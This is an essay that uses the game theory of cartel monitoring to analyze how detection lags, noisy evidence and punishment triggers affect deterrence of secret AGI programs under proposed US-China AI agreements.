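# Detection delay and noisy evidence in deterring secret AGI programs

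## The problem of a secret program and the game used to study it

A secret AI program is development that a party to an international agreement hides because the agreement forbids it. Such programs are a concern whenever rival states consider limiting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, or on superintelligence, which would go well beyond that level. The states might pause development, cap its scale or pool it in a joint project. In each case, a government has to ask whether the other side is complying, and whether it would discover a violation in time. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

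Since the 1960s, economists have studied a problem with the same structure: how cartel members keep one another from secretly undercutting their agreed price. The resulting theory of repeated games with imperfect monitoring covers parties who interact repeatedly, could each gain by cheating, and see one another's conduct only late or through unreliable evidence. Economists can use it to work out how much cooperation the fear of later punishment can support.

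### Two proposals and the state of diplomacy

The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, a little less than was used to train several near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also track AI chips, forbid large clusters outside monitored sites and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI development.

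Scher and colleagues expect every party to the agreement to want assurance against secret projects, and they list covert state-backed efforts by its members among the ways it could fail. In a follow-up post answering the objection that states would cheat, the MIRI team is optimistic about finding most chips, but the post's author guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 Nvidia H100s could stay hidden.

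Plan A is less restrictive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course rather than predicting it. Rodriguez and Cox describe how it would work in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Each government would police the AI companies on its own soil, and governments could check on one another without a global regulator. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity built under it. To make this possible, they would give rivals kill switches or place new data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. By their account, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare, and a project running on smuggled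 chips could not keep up with the open ones.

No agreement of either kind exists as of early December 2026. At a summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, writes that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs". The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commits the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear even which incidents would justify using the channel.

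In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits how AI is used but not its development, and Bessent said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their lead. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December. Verification is also at the proposal stage. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, among other things, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification. What follows therefore concerns agreements that states might make, and there is no record of compliance to consult.

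### One round of the game

In the game, two states, A and B, have signed a deal. In each period, say a year, each state either complies or defects by running a covert program. The payoffs below come from a teaching example in Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), with the labels changed. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
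| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A payoff of zero represents an open race, the outcome without an agreement. The cooperation payoff, π, is what each party gains per period over that outcome while both comply; here π = 2. For an AI agreement, it would include a lower risk of losing control of the technology and the money saved by not racing. The temptation, g, is the extra that a lone defector gets on top of π. Here g = 1, so the defector gets 3. The party that complied alone gets −1, which is worse than an open race, because it held back while its rival kept developing the technology.

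If the two states play only once, both defect. A does better by defecting whether B complies (3 against 2) or defects (0 against −1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore get 0, although they would each get 2 if both complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A government can defect out of ambition or, without any ill will, out of fear of being the only one to comply. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that someone else's covert project succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

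One can doubt that g is positive. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, would see nothing to gain by building it in secret. In the online discussion of Plan A, one reader wanted AI research kept from the public, with Chinese officials always present in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments might then learn of a very efficient method for building superintelligence, and that each could use it without the other's knowledge. This reader suggested that the deal would survive if each government were so convinced of the danger that it would hold back even when unobserved, but that takes far more conviction than signing a treaty does.

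Milder fear may not remove the dilemma either. Two worried governments would probably settle on a lower cap, but each might still see an advantage in somewhat exceeding it. The rest of the analysis assumes g is above zero.

### What repetition changes

In the repeated game, the same two states face the same choice every year, with no known last year. If they knew which year was the last, both would defect in it because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Expecting this, they would have no reason to comply the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. Scher and colleagues' draft happens to avoid this problem because its restrictions have no fixed end date and last until AI development stops being catastrophically dangerous.

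Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9 per year, a payoff of 2 next year is worth 1.8 today, and the same payoff a year later is worth 1.62. The discount rate, r, describes the same discounting per unit of time. A payoff t years away has weight e^(−rt), so a yearly δ of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 10.5%. Politicians who think mainly of the next election have a low δ. So does a government that expects the agreement to collapse soon whatever it does, because it gives little weight to benefits it does not expect to receive.

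In a repeated game, each party can base its actions on what the other has done. A party using a trigger strategy complies until there is sufficient evidence of a defection, then punishes for a set time or forever. In the harshest simple version, which economists call grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently, and both parties go back to what they would do without an agreement. This phase is called reversion, and its payoff is zero.

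Suppose for the moment that each state sees immediately, and with certainty, what the other did in the period just ended. With δ at 0.9, permanent compliance is worth

2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

A state that defects gets 3 this year and zero ever after, for a total of 3. It gets 1 more this year than by complying, but loses future cooperation worth 18. A very impatient government would defect, because with δ at 0.2 compliance is worth only 2.5.

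In symbols, complying pays whenever π / (1 − δ) is at least π + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g / (π + g).

For π = 2 and g = 1 the threshold is one third, and almost any government would meet it. But the threshold rises with g, the temptation to cheat. If g were 18, a state would need a δ of at least 0.9 to stay in the deal, and at exactly 0.9 it would be indifferent between complying and cheating. The low threshold in the first example therefore depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Nobody has measured g for a secret lead in AI, and there are reasons to think it is large.

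When the condition holds, grim trigger by both sides is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. The threat also has to be one that the punisher would carry out. Reversion meets this requirement because once B is going to defect forever, A's best reply is to defect as well.

Heavier penalties need a separate argument for why the threat to impose them is credible. Destroying a rival's data centers could start a war, and threatening to do so deters nobody if the state making the threat would rather let the matter drop. The MIRI team answers that leaders who regard preventing superintelligence as self-defense would treat such an attack as a credible option. That may be true of leaders who hold this belief, but the strength of the deterrent then depends on how many leaders hold it.

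Punishment need not last forever. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, a single year of reversion reduces the defector's payoff by 1.8 in present value, which is more than it gained by defecting. Both sides can resume the deal after that year. When observation is perfect, it hardly matters whether the punishment is short or permanent, because the threat works and nobody has to carry it out.

These examples are instances of the folk theorem, a general result so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Loosely stated, if the parties are patient enough, repeated play can support any outcome that is possible in the game and gives each party more than it could secure alone. In the table above, a state can always guarantee itself zero by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible split that leaves both states above zero, including lopsided ones. For example, a deal might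 allow A to run an otherwise forbidden program every second year while B always complied. A would average about 2.5 per year and B about 0.5, and sufficiently patient states could sustain even that deal, since B still prefers 0.5 to zero.

The theorem shows only that cooperation can hold, not that it will. Mutual defection in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Wolitzky notes that economists usually map the whole set of equilibria and only sometimes assume, implicitly, that the players will settle on a cooperative one. That is a large assumption for governments that have so far agreed only to exchange views.

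The arithmetic also depends on play continuing after a defection. In the baseline model, the parties face the same game with the same payoffs in the next period, whatever happened in this one. A firm that cheats on a cartel for a year still faces its competitors the year after. But a covert program that produced superintelligence might leave the other parties unable to respond, a danger that arms control specialists call breakout. The state would then never suffer the loss of 18 that deterred it from cheating in the example.

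### Why the theory comes from cartels

Members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each can win customers by secretly offering a discount. If one is caught, the others cannot sue, because cartels are illegal in most countries. Only the prospect of a price war deters members from cheating. States under an AI agreement are in a similar position. They can sign a valid treaty, but no court can compel a great power to honor it, so compliance depends on how each state expects the others to respond to a breach.

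Collusion among firms became one of the main uses of repeated games, and studying it led economists to drop the assumption that every player sees every move. A discount that rivals could see at once would hardly be worth offering. In 1964, George Stigler considered firms that each see only their own sales and must guess whether a bad month reflects weak demand or a competitor's secret price cut. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled firms that all see the same market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand drops.

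The analogy has limits besides breakout. A price war costs the firms some profit and benefits their customers, whereas a renewed AI race could harm people in every country, including the one that resumed racing as a punishment.

### Four defects of evidence

Imperfect monitoring covers four defects, and evidence can have one without the others. Suppose B fills a disused factory with chips in January and starts a forbidden training run.

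A's analysts notice the factory's power consumption in October. Their evidence may be conclusive, but by then B has had nine months of the temptation payoff. The detection lag is the time from the start of a defection until others have evidence they will act on. A response delay follows while A persuades its allies and prepares sanctions.

Evidence can also arrive quickly but be weak. A building that draws a lot of power might be a smelter or a permitted data center, so the same satellite image could come from a state that is complying. Economists call such evidence noisy. If A punishes on noisy evidence, it will sometimes punish an innocent party, and if it waits for proof, it will miss some real violations.

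It also matters who sees the evidence. If A learned about the factory from an agent inside B's government, it may be unable to show anyone the evidence without exposing the agent. Other members of the agreement then hear only an accusation and a denial. Economists call A's evidence a private signal. An inspection report that goes to all members is a public signal, which has the advantage that they can all base their actions on the same fact.

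Lastly, evidence may show that somebody cheated without showing who. For example, inspectors might find that a shipment of chips went missing on a route through several member states. In Wolitzky's example, the two partners see a single result that depends on both their efforts, so a bad result reflects equally badly on both. Penalizing one partner to reward the other after a bad result would give the first more reason to work and the second less, which leaves only a punishment that falls on both.

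## How a detection lag weakens the threat of punishment

Suppose evidence is always conclusive but arrives late. A's analysts are certain to find B's converted factory eventually, and the agreement ends the day they do. If the search takes long enough, the prospect of losing the agreement no longer deters B.

Only three quantities determine when a detection lag is too long for the threat of punishment to deter cheating. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies the problem for partners in a joint venture, and *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives the same condition for states that have signed a treaty.

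### The longest lag that still deters

Time is continuous here, so π and g are payoffs per year. If B complies forever, it receives π every year, and this stream is worth π/r today, where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent payoff of 1 per year is worth 20.

If B starts a covert program today, it receives π + g per year until the others find out at time L. After that the parties revert to an open race, which pays zero. The present value of cheating is therefore

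(π + g)(1 − e^(−rL)) / r.

The factor 1 − e^(−rL) is the share of a permanent stream's value that falls within the first L years. With r at 5% and a lag of two years, it is about 9.5%. B does at least as well by complying as by cheating if

(π + g)(1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ π.

Collecting the terms in e^(−rL) gives

e^(−rL) ≥ g / (π + g),

and taking logarithms gives the longest lag the agreement can bear:

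rL ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

The effective discount factor, e^(−rL), is the weight a would-be defector puts on punishment after accounting for the detection lag. It must meet the same threshold, g / (π + g), that δ had to meet in the yearly game, so a lag works like a longer period between moves. With the yearly game's values (π = 2, g = 1, δ = 0.9), B could expect to stay hidden for up to 10.4 years and still prefer to comply. If g were 18, the limit would be exactly one year.

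Because r and L appear only as a product, a longer lag and a higher discount rate weaken deterrence in the same way. A government that discounts at 5% and expects to stay hidden for two years is in the same position as one that discounts at 30% and expects to stay hidden for four months. Pearce and colleagues state more broadly that, when monitoring is perfect, a lower interest rate, a shorter reporting lag and a shorter period during which players cannot change their actions all have the same effect. This equivalence does not hold when the evidence is noisy.

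The table gives the longest tolerable lag when π = 1.

| Discount rate | g = 1 | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 months |
| 30% a year | 2.3 years | 3.8 months | 12 days |

If cheating doubles what a state gets from the agreement, detection can take years and still deter cheating. If the extra gain is a hundred times the value of the agreement, even a patient government must expect discovery within a few months to be deterred. When the extra gain g is much larger than the agreement's value π, the longest lag that still deters cheating is close to π/(rg), so doubling g roughly halves the time inspectors have. Doubling the agreement's value to its members nearly doubles that time, even if monitoring doesn't improve.

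The temptation to cheat can also change over time. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith 2000) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which π and g are both 1 until an outside shock raises the temptation to 7 for one period. The discount factor needed to keep the state cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If the shock lasts until detection, the tolerable delay falls by about four fifths. A new training method that made secret development much cheaper could be such a shock, and an agreement designed for normal conditions might not survive it.

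The condition also has to hold for each party separately. Fearon notes that lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has less to lose and more to gain by reneging. For an AI agreement, the relevant limit is the one for the member that benefits least.

### Detection at an unpredictable time

A real defector would not know its lag in advance. An engineer might talk to a journalist next week, or nobody might notice the factory for a decade. If B knows the odds but not the date, the average of e^(−rL) over all possible lags takes the place of the single value, and the condition becomes

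E[e^(−rL)] ≥ g / (π + g).

The simplest case is detection at a constant rate μ, where the chance of discovery in the next month is the same however long the program has been running. The average lag is then 1/μ, the average of e^(−rL) is μ/(μ + r), and the condition reduces to

μ ≥ rg/π.

Considering one more day of cheating gives the same result. Cheating brings in g per unit of time, but it also destroys an agreement worth π/r at rate μ, for an expected loss of μπ/r per unit of time. Cheating therefore has no net benefit if g is at most μπ/r.

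On these assumptions, an unpredictable lag deters better than a fixed one of the same average length. If π = 2, g = 1 and r = 30%, punishment must have a weight of at least one third to deter B. A fixed lag of five years gives it a weight of only 0.22, so B cheats. If the lag is instead equally likely to be one year or nine, the weights are 0.74 and 0.07, which average 0.40, so B complies. Discovery four years early adds more weight than discovery four years late removes, because e^(−rL) falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

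*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the fixed delay that someone who discounts the future at a constant rate r would consider equivalent to a random delay L: −(1/r) ln E[e^(−rL)]. For the gamble between one year and nine, that fixed delay is about three years rather than five.

The advantage of constant-rate detection over a fixed lag shrinks as the temptation to cheat, g, grows, which is when an agreement would need it most. With r at 5% and π = g = 1, the average lag can be as long as 20 years under constant-rate detection, against 13.9 years for a fixed lag. At g = 10 the limits are 2 and 1.9 years, and at g = 100 they are almost identical. When the temptation is large, B cheats unless discovery comes soon, and over short periods the discount curve is nearly straight, so variation in the lag makes little difference.

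It is also doubtful whether people weigh uncertain dates in this way. If punishment at a random date is worse than punishment at the average date, then a prize at a random date should be better than one at the average date. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, tested that implication in an experiment with real incentives, and almost all subjects violated it. One possible explanation, which *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) develops, is that the weight people give to a reward falls slowly over short delays and faster later on. If leaders weighed punishments this way, uncertainty about a short lag would make them fear the punishment less. The experiment studied individuals waiting for prizes rather than governments expecting a penalty, so it does not settle the matter, but a treaty's designers should not count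 on uncertainty alone to strengthen deterrence.

B itself must also be uncertain about the lag, because a government that knows its site is exceptionally well hidden will calculate with that site's long lag rather than the average. If a program could win outright by a certain date, only the chance of discovery before that date would deter B.

A more robust reason not to schedule inspections is that B can plan around them. If inspectors come every January, B can start in February and count on eleven months without a visit, or pack up in December. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays for each inspection of a firm whose effort it cannot see. When the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. Scheduled reviews are better when it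 mainly wants information.

Inspections of American nursing homes are usually unannounced, but their timing tends to follow a pattern. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same cycle. Withholding the exact date is therefore not enough to sustain effort if the inspected party can guess roughly when the inspection will come.

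### From evidence to response

B also keeps its advantage during the response delay, so the sum of the detection lag and the response delay replaces L in every formula above. Fearon's lag already includes both, since it lasts until the other state can detect the breach and respond to it.

With g = 10 and r = 30%, the allowance is 3.8 months. If a coalition needs three months to agree on sanctions, its analysts have about 25 days to find the program. Another month of diplomacy would exceed the allowance, however good the satellites were. This is a problem for any treaty whose penalties escalate, as they do in the MIRI draft, because the harshest ones come last. The kill switches in Plan A would shorten the response, but they would work on declared data centers, so they could shut down B's open AI industry while leaving the hidden program running.

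The comparison so far assumes that the covert program benefits B from its first day, but a real program would have to install chips and train models first. Suppose B gains nothing extra for the first two years and g per year after that. Then only the time between the first gains and the response counts against the limit. A response that takes effect after two years and three months counts as a lag of three months. If the response takes effect before the program has produced anything, B loses the agreement and gains nothing, so cheating is not worthwhile at any discount rate.

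The table is therefore too pessimistic if "L" means time since B started building the factory. The size of the error depends on how early the gains begin. Some would come well before a finished model, such as what B's researchers learn from failed training runs.

### What the discount rate means for a government

In this model, a government's discount rate has to reflect everything that makes the agreement's future count for less, including factors unrelated to impatience. This is broader than an investor's discount rate, which reflects what money could earn elsewhere.

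The agreement may lapse for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a war over something else. If it lapses at a constant rate h per year, and both sides then receive a payoff of zero, the formulas still hold with r + h in place of r. With g = 10 and a lag of one year, a government complies only if its discount rate is below about 9.5%. A government with a pure time preference of 5% that sees a 3% yearly risk of collapse discounts at 8%, so it complies. If it comes to believe that the risk is 10%, it discounts at 15% and cheats, even though nothing else has changed, and its cheating makes collapse more likely.

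The expected arrival of AGI can work the same way, provided that it ends the game on equal terms for those who complied and those who did not. Plan A puts superintelligence in 2040 with a deal and 2030 without one. If these dates are treated as average waiting times from 2026, they correspond to yearly rates of about 7% and 25%, or 12% and 30% after adding 5% for time preference. At g = 10, the tolerable lag is then more than nine months for a government that believes the agreement will hold off superintelligence, and less than four months for one that does not. An agreement that slows AI development is therefore easier to enforce, but only if its members expect it to succeed.

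Fearon remarks that discount rates do not adequately capture the difference between open-ended cooperation and cooperation that lasts a limited time. If everyone knew that the restrictions would end in January 2040 and the total lag were three years, nobody could be punished for a program begun after January 2037, so cooperation would start to unravel three years early. Fearon gives little weight to such last-period effects because they depend on both sides knowing the end date for certain.

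A leader who cares only about what happens before leaving office, and who expects to stay five years on average, discounts the future by 20% a year on top of any other discounting. With a time preference of 5% and g = 10, this cuts the tolerable lag from 1.9 years to under five months.

McGillivray and Smith show that turnover can also strengthen deterrence. In their model, foreign states refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated, but resume as soon as a successor takes over. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by removing the leader, and they will do so if their loss from the removal is no greater than the value of cooperation, which is 18 with the yearly payoffs used earlier. A leader who is easy to remove then stands to lose office as well as the agreement. If ψ is the value of a year in office, the leader gains nothing by cheating when δ is at least g / (g + ψ). Here ψ replaces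 π, and a politician may well value a year in office more than π.

The argument fails for rulers who are hard to remove, so the ordinary condition still applies to them. It also depends on citizens learning of the breach while the leader is still in office, and after a lag of several years the leader may have retired.

Members of an agreement may differ in how patient they are. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest yearly benefit that deters a state from cheating, π ≥ g(e^(rL) − 1). With g = 10 and a one-year lag, a state that discounts at 5% needs a benefit of about 0.5, while one that discounts at 30% needs about 3.5. An agreement that yields these two states a total of 4.2 a year could hold if the impatient state received 3.5 and the patient state 0.7, but it would fail if they each received 2.1.

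This is one way impatience can increase bargaining strength. Blaydes (2004), in *Rewarding Impatience*, explores this possibility with a version of Fearon's model and applies it to the division of oil profits within OPEC. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, found computer-related errors in the OPEC estimates and recalculated them, so the theoretical point is more reliable than the original estimates.

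### Whether states discount at all

One can object that no government computes e^(−rL). Cabinets argue, ministries have their own time horizons, and leaders may ignore the distant future until a crisis forces them to consider it. In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, Streich and Levy (2007) note that political scientists have mostly just applied the exponential model from economics, and they review behavioral findings that contradict it.

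Much of the argument holds without exponential discounting. Suppose a government weights future years in any pattern. If it cheats, it gets π + g per year during the lag and nothing afterwards. If it complies, it gets π every year. It therefore complies if the years in the lag carry no more than π / (π + g) of the total weight. With π = 1, this limit is half the total weight for g = 1, one eleventh for g = 10, and about 1% for g = 100.

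A government that always looks twenty years ahead and cares equally about each of those years has no discount rate in the usual sense. At g = 10, the threat of punishment would deter it only if the lag were no longer than about 1.8 years. For a government that puts a third of all its weight on the coming year, spread evenly over the months, the limit would be little more than three months. The discount rate is a convenient summary of such patterns, and the exact numbers in the table are no more than that. With any of these patterns, a large temptation leaves room for only a short lag.

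A more serious difficulty arises before states have an agreement to enforce. Fearon shows that states that value the future highly have more reason to hold out for better terms when negotiating. In one version of his model, where neither side knows how much delay hurts the other, the expected time to agreement is about 1.08/r, where r is the discount rate. This gives 3.6 years at a rate of 30% and almost 22 years at 5%. The model has only two possible deals, each giving one side everything, so these figures are not forecasts for Washington and Beijing. Still, the patience that makes a long detection lag tolerable could delay a treaty until there was little left for it to restrain.

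Patience may also make a declining power more dangerous. *The Dark Side of the Future* takes up Streich and Levy's argument that a state that expects to fall behind has a stronger incentive to go to war now the more weight it gives to the future. The lag condition leaves this out because π and g stay the same from year to year. If a government thought its rival would gain steadily under the agreement, being very patient could make it unwilling to wait.

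## Noisy evidence and punishment without proof

Now suppose A's evidence arrives promptly but is noisy, like the satellite image that could show either a forbidden cluster or a smelter. A has to decide whether to treat the agreement as broken, and before B built anything, it knew that A would face this choice.

Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem of this kind. A member that secretly cuts its price will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. Buyers are unreliable witnesses because they sometimes invent discounts to see whether other sellers will match them. But a price cut is only worthwhile if it wins sales the seller would not otherwise make, so the other members watch for unexpected shifts in sales. Some customers change suppliers for innocent reasons, so the members have to judge whether more customers have switched than chance would explain.

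### Detection as a statistical problem

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), a commentary published with a reprint of the article, compares the cartel's problem to a game with a die that may be loaded. Suppose a player would expect to lose 30% of rounds with a fair die but loses 40%. Over 50 rounds, this is only mildly suspicious, because a fair die would produce at least that many losses about one time in twelve. Over 100 rounds, the chance falls to about one in fifty, and over 1,000 it is practically zero. Waiting for more rounds therefore improves the evidence but lengthens the detection lag.

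In Stigler's model, buyers usually return to their regular supplier. A firm suspects a rival when the firm has lost unusually many regular customers and the rival has gained unusually many of them, each by at least one standard deviation (a measure of typical chance variation). Chance alone produces this combination about 10% of the time. Stigler then calculates how much business a cheat could take without arousing suspicion.

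Having more buyers makes cheating harder, because chance fluctuations average out. With two sellers and 90% of customers returning, an increase from 50 buyers to 200 halves the gain a cheating seller can make undetected, from 6% of average sales to 3%. Cheating is also harder when buyers are loyal. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, the undetected gain from each rival roughly doubles, from 4.2% to 8.2%, if the share of returning customers falls from 95% to 70%.

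Having more sellers makes cheating easier. The amount a cheat can safely take from each rival hardly depends on how many rivals there are, so the total grows roughly in proportion to their number. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and 90% loyalty, a cheat can take 5.4% from each rival, or about 50% in all. If the nine others pool their records, the total it can safely take falls to about 29%. A weakness of pooling is that one of the firms contributing records may be the cheat.

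A covert AI program could collect chips in the same way, by diverting so few from each of many countries that each country's losses look normal. An export agency that looked only at its own records would find nothing unusual. A shared register would reduce what the program could take, though not to zero.

Stigler also considers price cuts offered to many small customers. If each customer has a 1% chance of tipping off a rival, the chance that at least one does so is 63% for 100 customers and above 99.99% for 1,000. A program with a thousand employees would be just as unlikely to stay secret if each employee independently had a 1% chance of leaking. But the engineers in a state program would share an employer, a security service and the same penalties for talking, so their leaks may not be independent.

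Stigler concludes that a cartel whose members detect price cuts slowly and incompletely must either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or operate only in markets it can police. The equivalents for AI would be a mild cap or a strict cap covering only large data centers.

### Green and Porter's model

Stigler sets thresholds for suspicion but does not work out what happens when an innocent firm crosses one. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines that case. In the model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only its own output and the market price. The price depends on total output and on a random shock to demand that no firm can observe.

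The firms agree on restricted quotas, a trigger price and a length of punishment. They keep to their quotas as long as the price stays at or above the trigger. If it falls below, they all revert to the output they would choose without an agreement. This punishment lasts for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time. The firms then return to their quotas until the price next falls below the trigger.

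Let p be the false alarm rate, here the chance per period that the price falls below the trigger although everyone complies, and let T be the number of periods of reversion. The value of being in the cartel, V, then satisfies

V = π + (1 − p)δV + pδ^(T+1)V.

A member earns π now. With probability 1 − p, cooperation continues in the next period. Otherwise the member earns nothing for T periods, and cooperation resumes after that. (Green and Porter's own equation includes the profits firms earn during reversion, which are zero here because all payoffs are measured from the no-agreement outcome.) Solving for V gives

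V = π / (1 − δ + pδ(1 − δ^T)).

Without false alarms, this value is π/(1 − δ), which equals 20 in the earlier example with perfect observation. False alarms lower it as an extra discount rate would, and they lower it more the longer each reversion lasts.

A firm in this model can cheat by any amount. If it produces slightly more than its quota, its profit rises, but the market price tends to be slightly lower and is a little more likely to fall below the trigger. The firm has no reason to exceed its quota if the two effects balance at that point:

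extra profit from one more unit = added chance of reversion × δ(1 − δ^T)V.

The expression after the multiplication sign is what a firm loses when reversion begins. The condition must hold for every firm at once, so the quotas that would earn the industry the most money may be impossible to sustain.

In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, p is 2.5% and reversion lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, and the firms are in a price war about a fifth of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

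One of the model's two odd results is that nobody ever cheats. The threat of reversion makes keeping to the quota each firm's most profitable choice, and the firms can all work this out because they know one another's costs. So when the price collapses, they learn only that demand was weak.

The other is that they start a price war anyway. No firm wants to hold to its quota alone while the others expand their output. And if the firms made a habit of excusing low prices as bad luck, they would excuse cheating too, so overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it.

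In Green and Porter's model, a sudden price collapse followed by a recovery is a regular part of a working cartel. According to them, the usual view was that such episodes showed a cartel breaking down and re-forming, or established firms fighting off a newcomer. An AI agreement whose members occasionally suspended it for a fixed time could also be working as designed, although outsiders would have trouble telling it from one that was falling apart.

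### From market prices to anomalies

The elements of the model correspond to those of an AI agreement as follows.

| Cartel | AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Output above the quota | Computing power used in a covert program |
| Market price | Anomalies found by inspectors and intelligence services |
| Shocks to demand | Innocent causes, such as a smelter or a lost shipping record |
| Trigger price | The level of anomalies at which the parties suspend the agreement |
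| Price war | A resumed race for a set time |

Green and Porter state four conditions an industry must meet for their model to apply. An AI agreement clearly meets only one, that the evidence is imperfectly related to what the parties do, and even that holds only for hidden facilities. If inspectors could establish beyond doubt what a declared data center was doing, no one would mistake compliance there for cheating and start a race.

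The evidence must also be public, which would exclude much of what intelligence services find. Green and Porter assume that each firm has an accurate idea of its rivals' costs, but governments do not know how much their rivals would gain from a secret lead. A bad signal would therefore be real evidence against B, since B might be more tempted to cheat than the agreement allowed for. Punishing B would be less perverse than in the model, but A could no longer be sure that the punishment was large enough to deter.

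The condition that most clearly fails is stability over time. Green and Porter's firms return from a price war to the same market they left. After a two-year race, both states would have better models and more chips, so the agreement they returned to would have to restrain a different technology. Even without a race, better chips and training methods would make a hidden cluster of a given size more capable each year. The parties would have to keep revising the trigger, which Green and Porter's model treats as fixed.

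The remaining condition is that firms can change only their output, so they cannot single out a suspect. States can, by imposing sanctions on one country or refusing to sell it chips. This difference from the model probably helps an agreement, and *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows how much it can matter. The paper uses Stigler's setting, where prices are secret and sales are known, and assumes that total demand is fixed. It proves that, in a broad class of such markets, no collusion can survive if punishments fall on all firms equally.

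In one example, two firms start a price war whenever either firm's market share exceeds 70%. A firm that secretly cuts its price makes its own share more likely to exceed 70% and its rival's less likely to. For small price cuts, these two effects cancel out exactly, so cheating does not raise the risk of a price war. An agreement between two states would have the same flaw if it lapsed whenever either state seemed to hold too large a share of a fixed supply of chips.

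Collusion becomes possible again if firms that sold more than their quotas compensate those that sold less. The citric acid cartel did this through sales between its members, and it hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. States could similarly agree that any state exceeding its allotment of chips must hand some over, whether it cheated or miscounted. This requires evidence that shows which state exceeded its allotment.

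### Choosing the trigger

To see what the trigger affects, suppose the parties combine all anomalies into one yearly score. Innocent causes make the score vary around its average in a bell curve, and a covert program raises that average by two standard deviations. If the score exceeds the trigger, both states race for T years and then resume the agreement. The payoffs are as before, with π = 2, g = 1 and δ = 0.9.

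By cheating for a year, B gains g and raises the chance of a race from the false alarm rate p to the detection rate q. It complies if

(q − p) × δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ g.

The table gives the shortest race, in whole years, that satisfies this condition. The trigger is in standard deviations above the average score under compliance.

| Trigger | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Average years of cooperation before a needless race | Length of race needed |
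|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 3 | 2 years |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 6 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 44 | 2 years |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 740 | 5 years |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 7% | 4,300 | 18 years |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2% | – | no length is enough |

With a trigger of 0.5, two compliant states would race for two years after only about three years of cooperation. So many false alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make the agreement less valuable and leave a cheat with less to lose. The race therefore has to be longer than with a trigger of 1, even though detection is more likely. With a trigger of 3, needless races almost disappear, but a covert program would go undetected in about five years out of six, and only the prospect of a five-year race deters B. With a trigger of 4, B would cheat even if the race were permanent.

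As the temptation g grows, the range of triggers that can deter B shrinks from both ends. If g is 4, no trigger below about 0.8 or above about 2.7 deters B, however long the race. If g is 18, the level at which perfect observation only just deters B, no trigger works.

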